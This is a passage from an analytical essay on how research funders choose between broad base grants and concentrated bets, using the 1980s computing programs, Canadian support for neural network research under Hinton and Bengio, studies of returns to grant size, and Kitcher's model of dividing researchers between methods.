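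A funder can be tolerant and give researchers time without making large grants. A Discovery Grant also lasts five years and lets its holder change topics, so the study supports part of the case for a broad base too. NSERC could still learn from Hughes's lenient first review, which ended 15.5% of appointments, while the second ended 28% of the remainder. In Canada's 2025 competition, 31% of researchers seeking their first renewal lost their grants, about twice the rate at Hughes's first review, although Hughes investigators were a far more select group.

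The study's main limit for minority agendas is how Hughes selects people. Each additional paper in the top 1% raised a scientist's chance of appointment by three or four percentage points. Scientists in a dismissed field will usually have fewer such papers, because they have fewer colleagues to cite them. So the study suggests that successful scientists become more adventurous when they have secure support, but it does not show that a jury like Hughes's would pick someone whose ideas were already out of favor.

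### Two expensive bets on the fashionable approach

The main objection to concentrated bets is that large programs tend to back whatever is already popular. Japan and the United States both did this in the 1980s, when expert systems were at the height of their popularity and neural networks were out of favor.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The project aimed to combine parallel computers with logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine infers the answers, according to *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, published by ICOT, the institute that did the research. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

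The engineers built working machines, and the IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models, including one with 512 processors. ICOT reported that some problems ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. But ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy the specialized ones. Roland and Shiman credit the project with strengthening Japan's computing infrastructure, although the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the same decade.

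DARPA began the Strategic Computing program in 1983, partly in response to Japan, and had spent just over $1 billion on it by 1993. It planned to develop chips, parallel computers and AI software together until they produced machine intelligence. DARPA promised each military service an application to show how the technology could be used. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy.

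The program never achieved machine intelligence. Its applications depended on expert systems, and Schwartz stopped investing in these when they made too little progress. DARPA did not deliver the land vehicle or the pilot's associate it had planned. But some narrower projects worked well. The Navy adopted two of its planning systems, and in 1990 the military used another to help move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. The program also showed that computers with very many processors could be practical for some problems. By the end, its managers had replaced the goal of machine intelligence with high-performance computing.

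Britain and the European Community started their own computing programs in response to Japan's. Their funding decisions were correlated because each was reacting to the same fear of falling behind, so researchers had fewer independent chances than there were large programs.

Supporters of concentrated bets can reply that these governments backed the majority view, so their disappointments are evidence of poor choice rather than of a problem with concentration. One percent of Strategic Computing's budget would have given a neural network laboratory $1 million a year for ten years, which would also have been a concentrated bet and, with hindsight, an excellent one. The reply fits the American program better than the Japanese one. Fifth Generation shared the general faith in rules and logic, but its choice of logic programming was less conventional, since many American AI researchers wanted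 machines built for LISP instead.

Even so, the size of a program can affect which research it funds, because it is difficult to raise a billion dollars of public money for an idea that most experts reject. Kahn, who conceived Strategic Computing, wanted to follow promising research wherever it led. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on specific military products because he believed that Congress, the White House and the armed services would not pay otherwise. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management* describes how Clinton Kelly, whom Cooper put in charge of finding applications, looked for ones that would suit the expected technology and interest the services.

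Roland and Shiman concluded that research this basic should aim for a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them. This is a good reason not to plan basic research around a single product, since one weak component can make the whole plan fail. It is a weaker argument against giving one laboratory a large grant and letting it choose its own problems. A private foundation can also do that more easily than DARPA could, because it does not need to persuade Congress. If it pays only for the agenda's minimum viable scale, it can probably afford several failed bets.

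## What kept neural network research alive in Canada

Supporters of broad funding and supporters of concentrated bets both point to the neural network researchers who worked in Canada while their field was out of favor. NSERC, which has named a prize after Geoffrey Hinton, says it supported his discovery research from 1986 to 2017. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that brings scientists from different universities together in long-running programs, lists him as a member from 1987 and funded a program he led from 2004. Several private foundations, companies and other public programs also supported him. Yoshua Bengio, the other main figure in Canada, had a different mix of funders.

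### Hinton's grants

Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists grants from well before he came to Canada. In 1982, when he joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the System Development Foundation gave him US$462,011 over three years to study networks of neuron-like processors. That was about US$154,000 a year for an assistant professor working on an idea that AI textbooks barely mentioned. The US Navy's research office and the NSF began funding him in 1986. That year, Hinton and two colleagues published a famous paper on backpropagation, the method neural networks still use to learn. It works backward from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed, so that a program can adjust all the weights at once. A foundation had therefore made a concentrated bet on Hinton, and he had co-written one of the field's central papers, before he had any Canadian money.

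The dates in the funders' accounts need some correcting. Hinton's first NSERC grant began in May 1987, two months before he became a professor at the University of Toronto. NSERC's date of 1986 may refer to the fiscal year in which it approved the grant. CIFAR's *It's only impossible until it's not* places Hinton in the first cohort of a program launched in 1983, but he was in Pittsburgh until June 1987 and dates his fellowship from that year, as does Sandusky. NSERC's three decades also include more than three years that Hinton spent in London, and he lists no base grant at all for the year from April 2001. (A second gap, in 2006-07, is probably a slip, because he describes that grant as lasting five years but gives dates and a total for four.)

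| Years | Where Hinton worked | NSERC base grant per year | Main other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–90 | Toronto | C$36,000 | CIFAR fellowship, Ontario research center, Apple, DuPont |
| 1990–93 | Toronto | C$55,428 | CIFAR fellowship, Ontario research center, federal robotics network, Apple |
| 1993–96 | Toronto | C$61,750 | CIFAR fellowship, Ontario research center, federal robotics network |
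| 1996–98 | Toronto | C$82,500 | CIFAR fellowship, Ontario research center, federal robotics network |
| 1998–2001 | London | C$82,500, awarded to March 2001 | Gatsby Foundation, £10 million over ten years |
| 2002–07 | Toronto | C$121,000 | Canada Research Chair, C$200,000 a year; CIFAR program from 2004 |
| 2007–12 | Toronto | C$122,000 | CIFAR program, renewed; NSERC prize money from 2011 |
| 2012–17 | Toronto, and half-time at Google from 2013 | C$122,000 | Google, NSERC prize money |

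The base grants were a fairly small part of Hinton's budget. They paid him about C$645,000 between his arrival in Toronto and his departure for London. Over the same period, the Information Technology Research Center of Ontario awarded him just over C$1 million, including one grant he shared with a colleague. A federal robotics network awarded about C$950,000, most of which he shared with three others. If one adds equipment, company money and NSERC's more targeted grants, the base grants were between a sixth and a quarter of the total, depending on how one counts the shared awards.

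Apple and DuPont gave Hinton about US$260,000 between 1988 and 1991, when neural networks were becoming fashionable. From 1992 to 2006, he lists less than C$20,000 in company funding, while his NSERC grant more than doubled over roughly the same years.

NSERC's panels often renewed grants out of habit at the time, but they raised Hinton's by 54% in 1990 and by 34% in 1996, which suggests that they admired his work. By 2012 the median new Discovery Grant in computer science was C$22,000 a year and the average was C$26,185, according to *NSERC Discovery Grants 2012 in Computer Science* (2013). Hinton's renewal that year paid C$122,000. If NSERC had divided its computer science money equally, he would have lost nearly four fifths of his grant, so his case is poor evidence for giving everyone the same small amount.

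In University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton recalls that most people in AI were confident neural networks would never work. His colleague Graeme Hirst remembers the same majority view in Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story*. Yet the main American AI association made Hinton a fellow in 1991, and Britain's Royal Society did so in 1998. Reviewers can think highly of a scientist while doubting their idea, so a funder that rates people more than projects will sometimes support a minority agenda.

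The largest bet on Hinton came from Britain. In 1998 the Gatsby Foundation committed £10 million over ten years to a new computational neuroscience unit at University College London, with Hinton as founding director. This was more than C$2 million a year at the exchange rates of the time, though it paid for a whole unit and continued after he left. Hinton therefore spent part of the worst period for neural networks in London.

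He returned to Toronto in late 2001. By the end of 2002, Canadian funders had given him a base grant of C$121,000 a year, a research chair worth C$200,000 a year for seven years, and nearly C$490,000 for computing equipment. CIFAR's new program didn't start until two years later.

### Bengio in Montreal

Bengio's career is a better test of broad base funding, because he was far less established when he needed the money. NSERC scholarships paid for his doctorate and a postdoctoral year at MIT, according to *Main titles and distinctions* on his website. He then spent a year at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, with Yann LeCun. Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio later founded, dates their collaboration there from 1992 to 1997. In about 1993 he became a professor at the Université de Montréal, where nobody else worked on machine learning or neural networks.

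In an interview with Taylor (2018), *Q&A with Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said he began with a group of three and had little money for postdocs. He said NSERC cared less about whether he followed his proposal than about whether he had good work to report years later. His university let him teach two courses instead of three for his first seven years. In 2000 he received a Canada Research Chair, and his teaching fell to one course.

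Bengio also took contracts from companies, usually for one to three years, and spent some of the money on longer-term research. He doubted that anyone had expected this, but thought the Canadian system encouraged it by underfunding basic science. So NSERC's money gave him freedom, but it wasn't enough for the research he wanted to do. The contracts also had a drawback, because he worked on many applications in the 1990s and later regretted spreading himself so thin. He blamed this partly on anxiety about publishing enough to get tenure. Remote conversations with Hinton helped him concentrate on problems that mattered more in the long run.

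The size of Bengio's early Discovery Grants is uncertain. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists C$555,000 in NSERC prize money for 2023 to 2028 and a C$499,400 grant from 2022, but he was by then one of the most famous computer scientists in the world, so these awards are a poor guide to his early funding. If his grants in the 1990s were near the middle of the range for his field, they would have paid for about one student at a time.

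Even so, he gives the system a good deal of credit. The McGill Tribune's *Yoshua Bengio on the future of AI* quotes him as saying that Canada succeeded in AI largely because it let professors study a subject "that no one cares about". A funder making a few large bets in 1993 would have had little reason to choose a new professor with no local colleagues in the field. NSERC funded most applicants, so it did not have to single him out.

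### CIFAR's two programs

CIFAR's first AI program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, was a mostly conventional group in which Hinton was a dissenter, not a bet on neural networks. CIFAR credits it mainly with work on computer vision and on knowledge representation, the study of how to write down facts so that a machine can reason with them. The program also helped bring to Toronto Raymond Reiter and Hector Levesque, who worked on the logic-based AI that most of the field preferred.

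Hinton's fellowship still mattered. He says in *Reach 2025* (Do, 2025) that he came to Canada partly because CIFAR offered it, and that it helped him do research alongside his teaching. This modest award to one person may have brought a laboratory to Canada.

The program's exact closing date is unclear. CIFAR describes about a decade of contributions after 1983, while Hinton lists his fellowship as running until 1998, when he left for London. He was not a fellow again until 2004, though CIFAR held two workshops with him in between, on the future of machine learning in July 2002 and on neural computation in December 2003. Neither NSERC nor CIFAR therefore supported Hinton continuously from 1987 to 2004. NSERC probably did support Bengio, who stayed in Montreal, throughout that period.

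In 2003 CIFAR gave Hinton C$10,000 to develop a proposal for a new program. It approved the program, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, the following year. Stephen Squires staged his bets in a similar way at DARPA, with a workshop and a very small grant before the main commitment.

Later accounts put the program's budget at C$1 million to C$10 million a year. Hinton's list gives C$2.5 million for the first five years and the same for the renewal in 2009, or C$500,000 a year. The highest estimate is hard to believe because it is nearly half of what CIFAR spent on all its core activities in a later period, which was about C$21 million a year according to ISED, the federal department responsible for industry and science.

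C$500,000 a year was little money for so many people. Sandusky names eleven early members, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Andrew Ng and Max Welling. Split equally, it would have given them about C$45,000 each, roughly an average Discovery Grant today. The program was a concentrated bet because it chose one idea and supported its members closely. It could not have paid for their laboratories, and many worked outside Canada and had other funders.

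The money helped them meet and teach. Hinton lists more than a dozen CIFAR workshops between July 2004 and April 2012, on subjects such as object recognition and models of time series. Starting in 2005, he also helped organize a five-day summer school each year. The first had 28 competitively chosen participants. The school was modeled on the "connectionist" summer schools that Hinton had helped run between 1986 and 1990. Connectionism is an older name for neural network research. Students whose departments had one neural network researcher or none got a rare chance to spend a week with the others and learn methods that papers left out.

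CIFAR normally funds programs for five years and renews most of them at least once (Research Money, *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*). This gave the neural network researchers some assurance that their meetings would continue. Their program, now called Learning in Machines & Brains, began its fifth term in 2025 (CIFAR, 2025).

### From the program to the results

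The first famous result came in 2006, two years after the program started, when Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a fast way to train deep belief networks, which have many layers. The method trains one layer at a time, without labeled examples. Each layer learns the patterns in the output of the layer below. Ordinary training can then adjust the whole network from a good starting point.

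The timing makes it difficult to credit CIFAR with much of this. Teh had finished a doctorate under Hinton in 2003 and Osindero in 2004. The method also depends on contrastive divergence, a shortcut for training single layers that Hinton published in 2002, shortly after leaving London. Gatsby's money, the earlier NSERC grants and the new research chair could all reasonably be given some credit for the 2006 paper. CIFAR's program probably did more to spread the method, since it brought together many of the people most likely to adopt it.

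Speech recognition followed in 2009, when Hinton's group trained a deep network to estimate which phoneme, or basic speech sound, a short slice of audio belonged to. The network outperformed the statistical models then in use. The Walrus' *How We Finally Taught Machines to Think* notes that the technology soon reached Android phones.

Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet contest in 2012 with a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors to every part of an image. They trained it by backpropagation on labeled photographs, using graphics processors for speed, and did not need the layer-by-layer method of 2006. Convolutional networks came largely from LeCun, who had developed them at Bell Labs. The most famous Canadian success therefore combined backpropagation, as described in a paper written in the United States, with a network design from an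 American company.

CIFAR's contribution is easier to see here. LeCun was a member of its program, which held a workshop in Toronto in May 2011 on using graphics processors for machine learning. In 2009, researchers had also released CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color images that became a standard test. The program helped researchers share the kinds of knowledge that the victory required, though this doesn't show that the program caused it.

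### Would the research have survived anyway?

Hinton and Bengio have both credited public funding with keeping the research alive. After winning the Nobel Prize in 2024, Hinton said that Canada had less money than the United States but used it wisely, and he singled out NSERC's support for curiosity-driven research. He had said much the same in 2017. Their accounts deserve some weight because neither man still needed the grants. But they gave much of this praise at celebrations or to organizations that had paid them, and they could speak only from their own experience. Bengio gave a more personal reason when asked about the hard years in *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence* (Smith, 2017), saying that people can be stubborn and that this time it had worked out.

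Universities paid the salaries of the researchers who persisted with neural networks. Hinton came to Toronto as a full professor. Bengio's university made a small bet on him as a new hire in an isolated subject, giving him one course less to teach each year for seven years. Without NSERC, both would probably have kept their jobs and written papers, at least once Bengio had tenure. But they would have trained fewer students, who turned out to be essential. Thirteen people finished doctorates under Hinton between 1991 and 1998. Two of them, Richard Zemel and Brendan Frey, were senior members of the CIFAR program a few years later. Sutskever finished his doctorate in 2012, the year of the ImageNet contest.

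Neural network research also continued outside Canada. LeCun worked at Bell Labs and later at New York University, and a foundation supported neural network researchers at the Swiss institute IDSIA. Within Canada, the province of Alberta backed reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. With so many patient funders, neural network research was unlikely to end just because one of them withdrew.

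University of Toronto's *'It all starts with discovery research,' federal science minister says* suggests that without public funding for Hinton, the breakthrough might have happened elsewhere or perhaps not at all. It would very likely have happened eventually, plausibly elsewhere, because fast graphics processors and large sets of labeled images would have existed anyway, and LeCun already had a suitable design. Canadian funding probably brought deep learning forward by some years and placed much of it in Toronto and Montreal. Even a few years could be worth far more than the grants cost, but we can't tell from the historical record how many years it was.

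### The agendas that went nowhere

Any funding system can look good if it is judged by its best result. NSERC spent C$5.95 billion on individual Discovery Grants between 1995 and 2016, according to *NSERC Open Data Exploration*. Hinton's base grants from 1987 to 2017 total about C$2.6 million, equal to less than 0.05% of that amount. The rest paid for much ordinary good science, and also for unfashionable ideas that stayed unfashionable because they were wrong. A fair test would require listing the minority research agendas of 1990 and finding out how many had base grants and what became of each.

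One can defend the program without such a test. If broad funding keeps hundreds of minority research agendas alive and one becomes as important as deep learning, the failures may not matter much. This applies Karnofsky's argument for hits-based giving to very small grants. But the defense requires an estimate of how often research survived because of the base grant. Hinton had other backers throughout, so the grant may rarely have been decisive for him.

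CIFAR's record has the same problem. Research Money calls the 2004 program CIFAR's most notable success, so it is a poor guide to how the institute's programs usually turn out. The federal government alone put C$154 million into CIFAR between 1987 and 2021, and much of that went to other subjects. If asked in 1987 for the most promising approach within its own AI program, CIFAR might well have picked logic.

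Still, the case weakens the objection that concentrated bets go to fashionable approaches. The big computing programs of the 1980s did back the fashionable approach, but three private organizations chose Hinton in 1982, 1998 and 2004, when his approach was unpopular. They were small enough not to need a consensus. Hinton was already eminent by the second and third decisions, though, so their choices are evidence that funders can back a distinguished scientist with an unpopular idea, which is easier than finding an unknown scientist.

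### Base first, community later

People often reconcile the two accounts by saying that base grants kept neural network researchers in their posts and CIFAR later made them a community. This is roughly right for Bengio, although the university provided his post, while NSERC supported his students and gave him freedom in his research. For Hinton, it leaves out the foundation that backed him before he came to Canada, the applied grants that supplied most of his budget in the 1990s, and the unit in London.

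CIFAR built on a community of researchers who already knew one another in 2004. Bengio and LeCun had organized an annual Learning Workshop together since 1998, and Bengio had consulted Hinton from a distance for years. CIFAR gave them regular meetings, a school for students and an institution that took them seriously when journals and conferences often did not.

The order of events mattered because CIFAR's C$500,000 a year was enough only for people who already had jobs and laboratories. It could support a network of researchers in several countries because universities paid their salaries and other funders paid for most of their research. The same sum would have employed perhaps five people without posts. The program would probably have added less in 1993, when Bengio was newly hired and Hinton still had ample applied grants. By 2004, it could invite students from the 1990s as colleagues.

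## Whether larger grants produce more

We can't tell from the history of one field in one country whether spreading money thinly wastes it. Critics of Discovery Grants suspected that it does, and funders elsewhere have been moving toward larger grants. In the largest program of China's National Natural Science Foundation, the average grant rose from 180,000 yuan in 2001 to 720,000 yuan in 2020, according to *How large of a grant size is appropriate?*. If larger grants produce more research per dollar, a funder would have to decide whether the variety that broad base funding supports is worth the lost research.

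### Returns to scale

Whether one large grant produces more than many small ones depends on how quickly output grows with grant size. A simple formula is output = grant^b, where returns to scale are diminishing if b is below 1 and increasing if b is above 1. If a funder splits twenty units of money into twenty equal grants, each produces one unit of output whatever b is, for a total of 20. A single grant of twenty units produces 20^b, which is about 4.5 if b is 0.5, exactly 20 if b is 1, and about 36 if b is 1.2.

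To estimate b, researchers plot the logarithm of output against the logarithm of funding and measure the slope. A slope of 0.5 means someone with 10% more money produces about 5% more output.

The formula assumes that all researchers are equally able. If one researcher produces twice as much as another with the same grant, and b is 0.5, total output is highest when the better researcher gets four times as much money. In general, the ideal grant is proportional to ability raised to the power 1/(1 − b). So diminishing returns justify equal grants only if researchers are about equally able or the funder cannot tell who is better.

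### Canadian grants and Canadian papers

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, estimated b for 374 scientists who won Discovery Grants in 2002. They compared each scientist's grant money over four years with the scientist's papers from 2003 to 2006 and the citations those papers had received by March 2012. The table gives their estimates.

| Measure of output | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
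|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the most-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Almost all of these are below 1, and Fortin and Currie concluded that many small grants would be more productive than a few large ones. But the estimates are imprecise. The three for total citations, and those for papers and most-cited papers in chemistry, don't differ from 1 by more than chance could explain, so on those measures large and small grants could be equally productive per dollar. Grant size explained between 3% and 28% of the variation between researchers.

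The very highly cited papers, roughly the top 5% in each discipline, are this study's closest equivalent to the hits that Karnofsky wanted to fund. Fortin and Currie compared one researcher who had twice the average grant with two who had average grants. The better-funded researcher's best paper was expected to get 58% more citations than the best paper of one researcher with an average grant. But results varied so much between researchers that funding a second one did more than doubling the first one's grant. The better-funded researcher's best paper got 14% fewer citations, on average, than the pair's best paper, and the pair's count of highly cited papers was 20% higher.

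NSERC's own figures from the 2008 review show a similar pattern. When the council sorted grant holders into four groups by grant size, the number of papers rose with grant size while average quality hardly changed. But its measure of quality was crude. Each paper was given the average citation rate of its journal, so a breakthrough and a forgettable paper in the same journal counted equally. Even on this measure, quality differed significantly with grant size in a few fields, including chemistry, physics and mathematics. The figures are decent evidence that people with small grants publish in similar journals to everyone else, but they can't show whether large grants lead to more important discoveries.

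Scientists often hold money from several funders, and Fortin and Currie had full amounts for only two. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, had much better funding data. They matched a Quebec government database of grants from more than 900 organizations, worth C$8.1 billion between 1998 and 2012, with the papers that 12,720 researchers published from 2000 to 2013. Their estimates of b ranged from 0.08 to 0.32, depending on the field and the measure.

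Those numbers are very low, but it would be unwise to plan a budget around them because they depend heavily on a few outliers. In the natural sciences and engineering, leaving out 60 statistical outliers among 3,142 researchers, or 2% of the sample, raised b from 0.32 to 0.92 for the number of papers and from 0.24 to 1.22 for highly cited papers. The 1.22 figure would favor large grants.

The outliers included the twenty best-funded scientists and engineers, who held 22% of their field's money. They had about forty times as much funding as their colleagues and published five times as many papers, which corresponds to a b of about 0.44. Their papers drew slightly fewer citations than average for their subjects. Many of them were deans or heads of department, and Mongeon and colleagues suspected that they had lent their reputations to applications while their co-applicants used the money.

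Mongeon and colleagues also fitted curves without assuming a formula. In most cases output rose fastest up to about C$50,000 a year. In the natural sciences and engineering it then rose more slowly until about C$300,000, after which it declined. Half of Discovery Grant holders had C$55,000 or less from all sources in 2007, so many of them were still in the range where output rose fastest, and somewhat more money might have been well spent on them. NSERC could therefore have spread its money too thinly, even though returns diminish at higher amounts.

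### Evidence from elsewhere

The broadest survey of such studies is *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019). They screened 3,567 articles and examined 92, of which 24 measured how funding affects research performance and 19 of those looked at grant size. In 17 of the 19, larger grants were associated with worse performance, made no difference, or brought diminishing returns above a certain size. The other two found that performance rose with funding but did not test whether the gains slowed at some point.

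The count of seventeen out of nineteen is less decisive than it sounds, because it combines studies that found no gains from extra money with studies that found diminishing gains. It also includes both Canadian studies above. The point at which returns diminished varied a lot. At one American institute, laboratories gained little from funding above about $300,000, while at another, returns diminished only for grants above $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large.

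Their survey includes a comparison of two sets of grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. In 2009 the institute made 458 grants in its usual way, with a median size of $1.87 million, and another 165 from economic stimulus money, with a median of $1.03 million. The two sets had about the same citation impact per million dollars. That looks like constant returns, with no advantage for either size.

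*Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) seems at first to contradict all this. The review, from the Office of Health Economics and RAND Europe, covered 60 studies. Of the 42 that allowed at most one overall conclusion about scale, 15 found larger operations more productive, 9 found them less productive, 7 found no difference, 3 found gains that later turned to losses, and 8 were unclear.

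The results differ mostly because the studies measured the size of different things. Nine of the 15 favorable results were for whole universities or institutes, where many people share expensive equipment and support staff. A large university can save money through this sharing even if its scientists all have modest grants. Only six studies looked at individual investigators, and their results were mixed. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues advised funders to decide case by case.

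Some equipment is too expensive to buy with small grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives large telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples. Funders can pay for these as shared facilities, like DARPA's chip-making service.

Research groups can also be too small. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that earlier work found a group needs about five to eight members, with no conclusive evidence of gains beyond that. NSERC estimated that in 2007 the average Discovery Grant holder's group had about six people, including the holder but not undergraduates. The grants paid fewer than half of the other members, so without additional money the average group would have had about three people. Supporters of a minority research agenda have trouble raising that money.

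A researcher can also hold one large grant or several small ones. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* reports that, among a group of highly successful researchers, 10% more total funding was associated with about 3.3% more papers but about 1.1% lower average quality. With total funding held constant, those with more separate grants published more papers of lower average quality, so a funder who counts papers would tend to overrate small grants.

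### New topics in Japan

Counting papers is a poor way to detect new ideas. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, instead counted the subject terms that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to biomedical articles. They called a term emerging if it was among the fastest-growing 5% in a given year. They examined 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013.

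Investigators with larger grants generally published more emerging keywords, but grants totaling less than 5 million yen (very roughly $45,000) had the best results per yen. Ohniwa and colleagues also counted keywords that became at least ten times as common within ten years. The number of such keywords per investigator rose with grant size only up to about 50 million yen, and was lower for the largest grants.

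The evidence that small grants produce more per yen is weaker than it looks. Ohniwa and colleagues credited each grant with everything its lead investigator published in the next six years, no matter who had paid for the work. Even if the grants had made no difference to anyone's research, small grants would have appeared more productive per yen, because the calculation would have divided the same output by less money. The method also ignored papers by co-investigators, as Ohniwa and colleagues acknowledge, and large grants tend to have more co-investigators.

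### Papers that would have appeared anyway

The Canadian estimates have a similar problem. Professors with a salary and some other funding will publish something even without a Discovery Grant. Suppose each professor writes three papers in four years without a grant, plus one more for every C$40,000 of grant money. A professor with C$40,000 then writes four papers, and one with C$80,000 writes five. Doubling the grant raises output by only 25%, so b appears to be about 0.3. Yet moving C$40,000 from one professor to another would leave the total number of papers unchanged. An estimate of b below 1 therefore does not by itself show that spreading money increases output.

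This pattern may appear in Fortin and Currie's data. In animal biology, the number of papers seemed unrelated to the grant below about C$25,000 a year, and in chemistry below about C$16,000. Above those amounts, b was 0.98 in animal biology and 1.12 in chemistry, so papers rose roughly in proportion to money. Fortin and Currie caution that they had too few researchers to be sure the slope changed.

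Another bias works in the opposite direction, making large grants look more productive than they are. No funder in these studies assigned grant sizes at random. Panels give more to scientists they consider better, and those scientists would probably publish more anyway. It is hard to say which bias is bigger.

Fortin and Currie got around part of the difficulty by following the same scientists as their grants changed. Those whose NSERC funding rose in the next four years did not, on average, publish more. This is probably their best evidence against larger grants, but few scientists had large changes in funding, because panels at the time kept most renewals close to the previous amount. The Howard Hughes study had a better comparison group and a much larger difference in funding, and it also found no gain in papers per dollar.

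Research that nobody could afford is missing from all of these data. Scientists with C$30,000 a year choose problems they can study for that amount, and they may study them very efficiently. Their papers don't show what would happen if a funder divided the budget of a C$200,000 genetics laboratory among six people who each wanted to run such a laboratory. The formula can't represent this case either, because it predicts some output from any grant, however small.

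Costs differ between fields too. Chemistry had the highest values of b for papers and citations in Fortin and Currie's table. In a 2025 study of American professors, research in chemistry and engineering depended the most on money relative to the researcher's time.

### Choosing the right people

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey, rather than paper counts, to estimate how productive professors believe they are. The survey asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would have paid 10 cents for a dollar of research funding. Bertolotti and colleagues reasoned that people who would pay more expect to produce more with the money. After adjusting for field and other characteristics, they estimated that professors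 at the 90th percentile expected about 30 times as much output from the same time and money as professors at the 10th percentile did.

They then worked out how to divide the existing money and administrative duties within each broad field to maximize output. The best division of funding was about as unequal as the real one, but different people got the money, and total output rose by 140% to 160%. Bertolotti and colleagues regard these gains as an upper bound. Professors' opinions of themselves are unlikely to be very accurate.

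Still, if even a tenth of the gain is real, finding the right people matters a good deal, and may matter more than the size of the grants. But the usual evidence (publications, citations and past grants) explained very little about who had too much or too little money, and professors with strong records tended to have slightly more than in the model's allocation. A funder should therefore concentrate its money if it has a better way to spot talent, but has less reason to if it relies on publication records.

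### Output per dollar and the survival of an agenda

Little evidence supports the claim that spreading money wastes it, at least for grants of the size most university scientists hold. As funding per researcher grows from tens of thousands of dollars a year to a few hundred thousand, output per dollar seems to stay level or fall. Above that, it probably falls in most fields. Recent work has not overturned this view, and *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (2026), a study of how NSERC divides its money between subjects, still cites the earlier findings of diminishing returns. The case for spreading money is weaker for very small grants and does not extend to research with high fixed costs.

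Output here means papers and citations, which Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* calls only "(very rough) proxies" for genuine discoveries. They are especially rough for a minority research agenda, which has few researchers to cite its papers. Emerging keywords can detect an idea that only a few people are using, but only if its use is growing unusually fast. They would probably miss an idea whose following stayed small and steady for fifteen years.

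Spreading money across many grants can also raise total output while reducing output on the subject the funder wants to protect. The foundation could give forty researchers $50,000 a year each or give $2 million to one laboratory that works only on the disfavored line. If b is 0.5, the forty grants yield 40 units of output and the laboratory about 6.3. But if only two of the forty researchers work on the disfavored line, the small grants yield just 2 units on it. At least seven would have to work on it for the small grants to produce more there than the laboratory. If b is 1, all forty would have to work on it just to match the laboratory.

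Even this comparison counts papers, and an agenda can survive for a long time with few papers if someone is training successors. Fortin and Currie did not measure training, but they thought it probably rises closely with funding. If so, $2 million pays for about as many students under either arrangement, but under the broad one, 38 of the 40 supervisors would be training students in something other than the agenda.

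## Who chooses, and whether unfashionable ideas get through

Two of forty grant holders can work on an out-of-favor idea only if whoever awards the grants approves their applications. Supporters of a broad base want to make that choice matter less by funding most applicants. Supporters of concentrated bets would give the choice to someone with better judgment or unusual taste. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of how a research community should divide itself among competing ideas, which can help a funder decide what to aim for.

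### Dividing researchers between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, pointed out that scientists who each follow the evidence sensibly may serve science badly as a group, because they will all work on the same idea. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous arguments that continents could not move, and most rejected continental drift. A few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

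Kitcher's model has two methods for solving one problem and a fixed number of researchers to divide between them. If n people use a method, the chance that it yields the answer is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k determines how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. Each new person adds less to the chance than the one before. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both work.

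Suppose there are 20 researchers, k is 0.1, and p is 0.6 for the likelier method and 0.3 for the other. Anyone working alone would be twice as likely to succeed with the likelier method, so all 20 have a reason to choose it. But the twentieth researcher to choose it raises the community's chance of success by less than one percentage point, and would raise it by nearly three points by being the first to try the other method instead.

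| Researchers on the likelier method | Researchers on the less likely method | Chance that the community finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 51.9% |
| 18 | 2 | 55.5% |
| 13 | 7 | 58.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 56.9% |

The best division keeps seven people on the less likely method, and even an equal split does better than having everyone use the same method. But in a community of seven researchers or fewer, all of them should use the more likely method, so researchers in a field that shrinks enough have a reason to drop its minority agendas.

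Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass. If eight people are enough to get everything out of a method, then by his second formula a lone dissenter achieves about 4% of what the method can yield, and four people achieve half. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who can move a whole group to the new method at once. This is a good argument for a concentrated bet on a research agenda that needs a critical mass.

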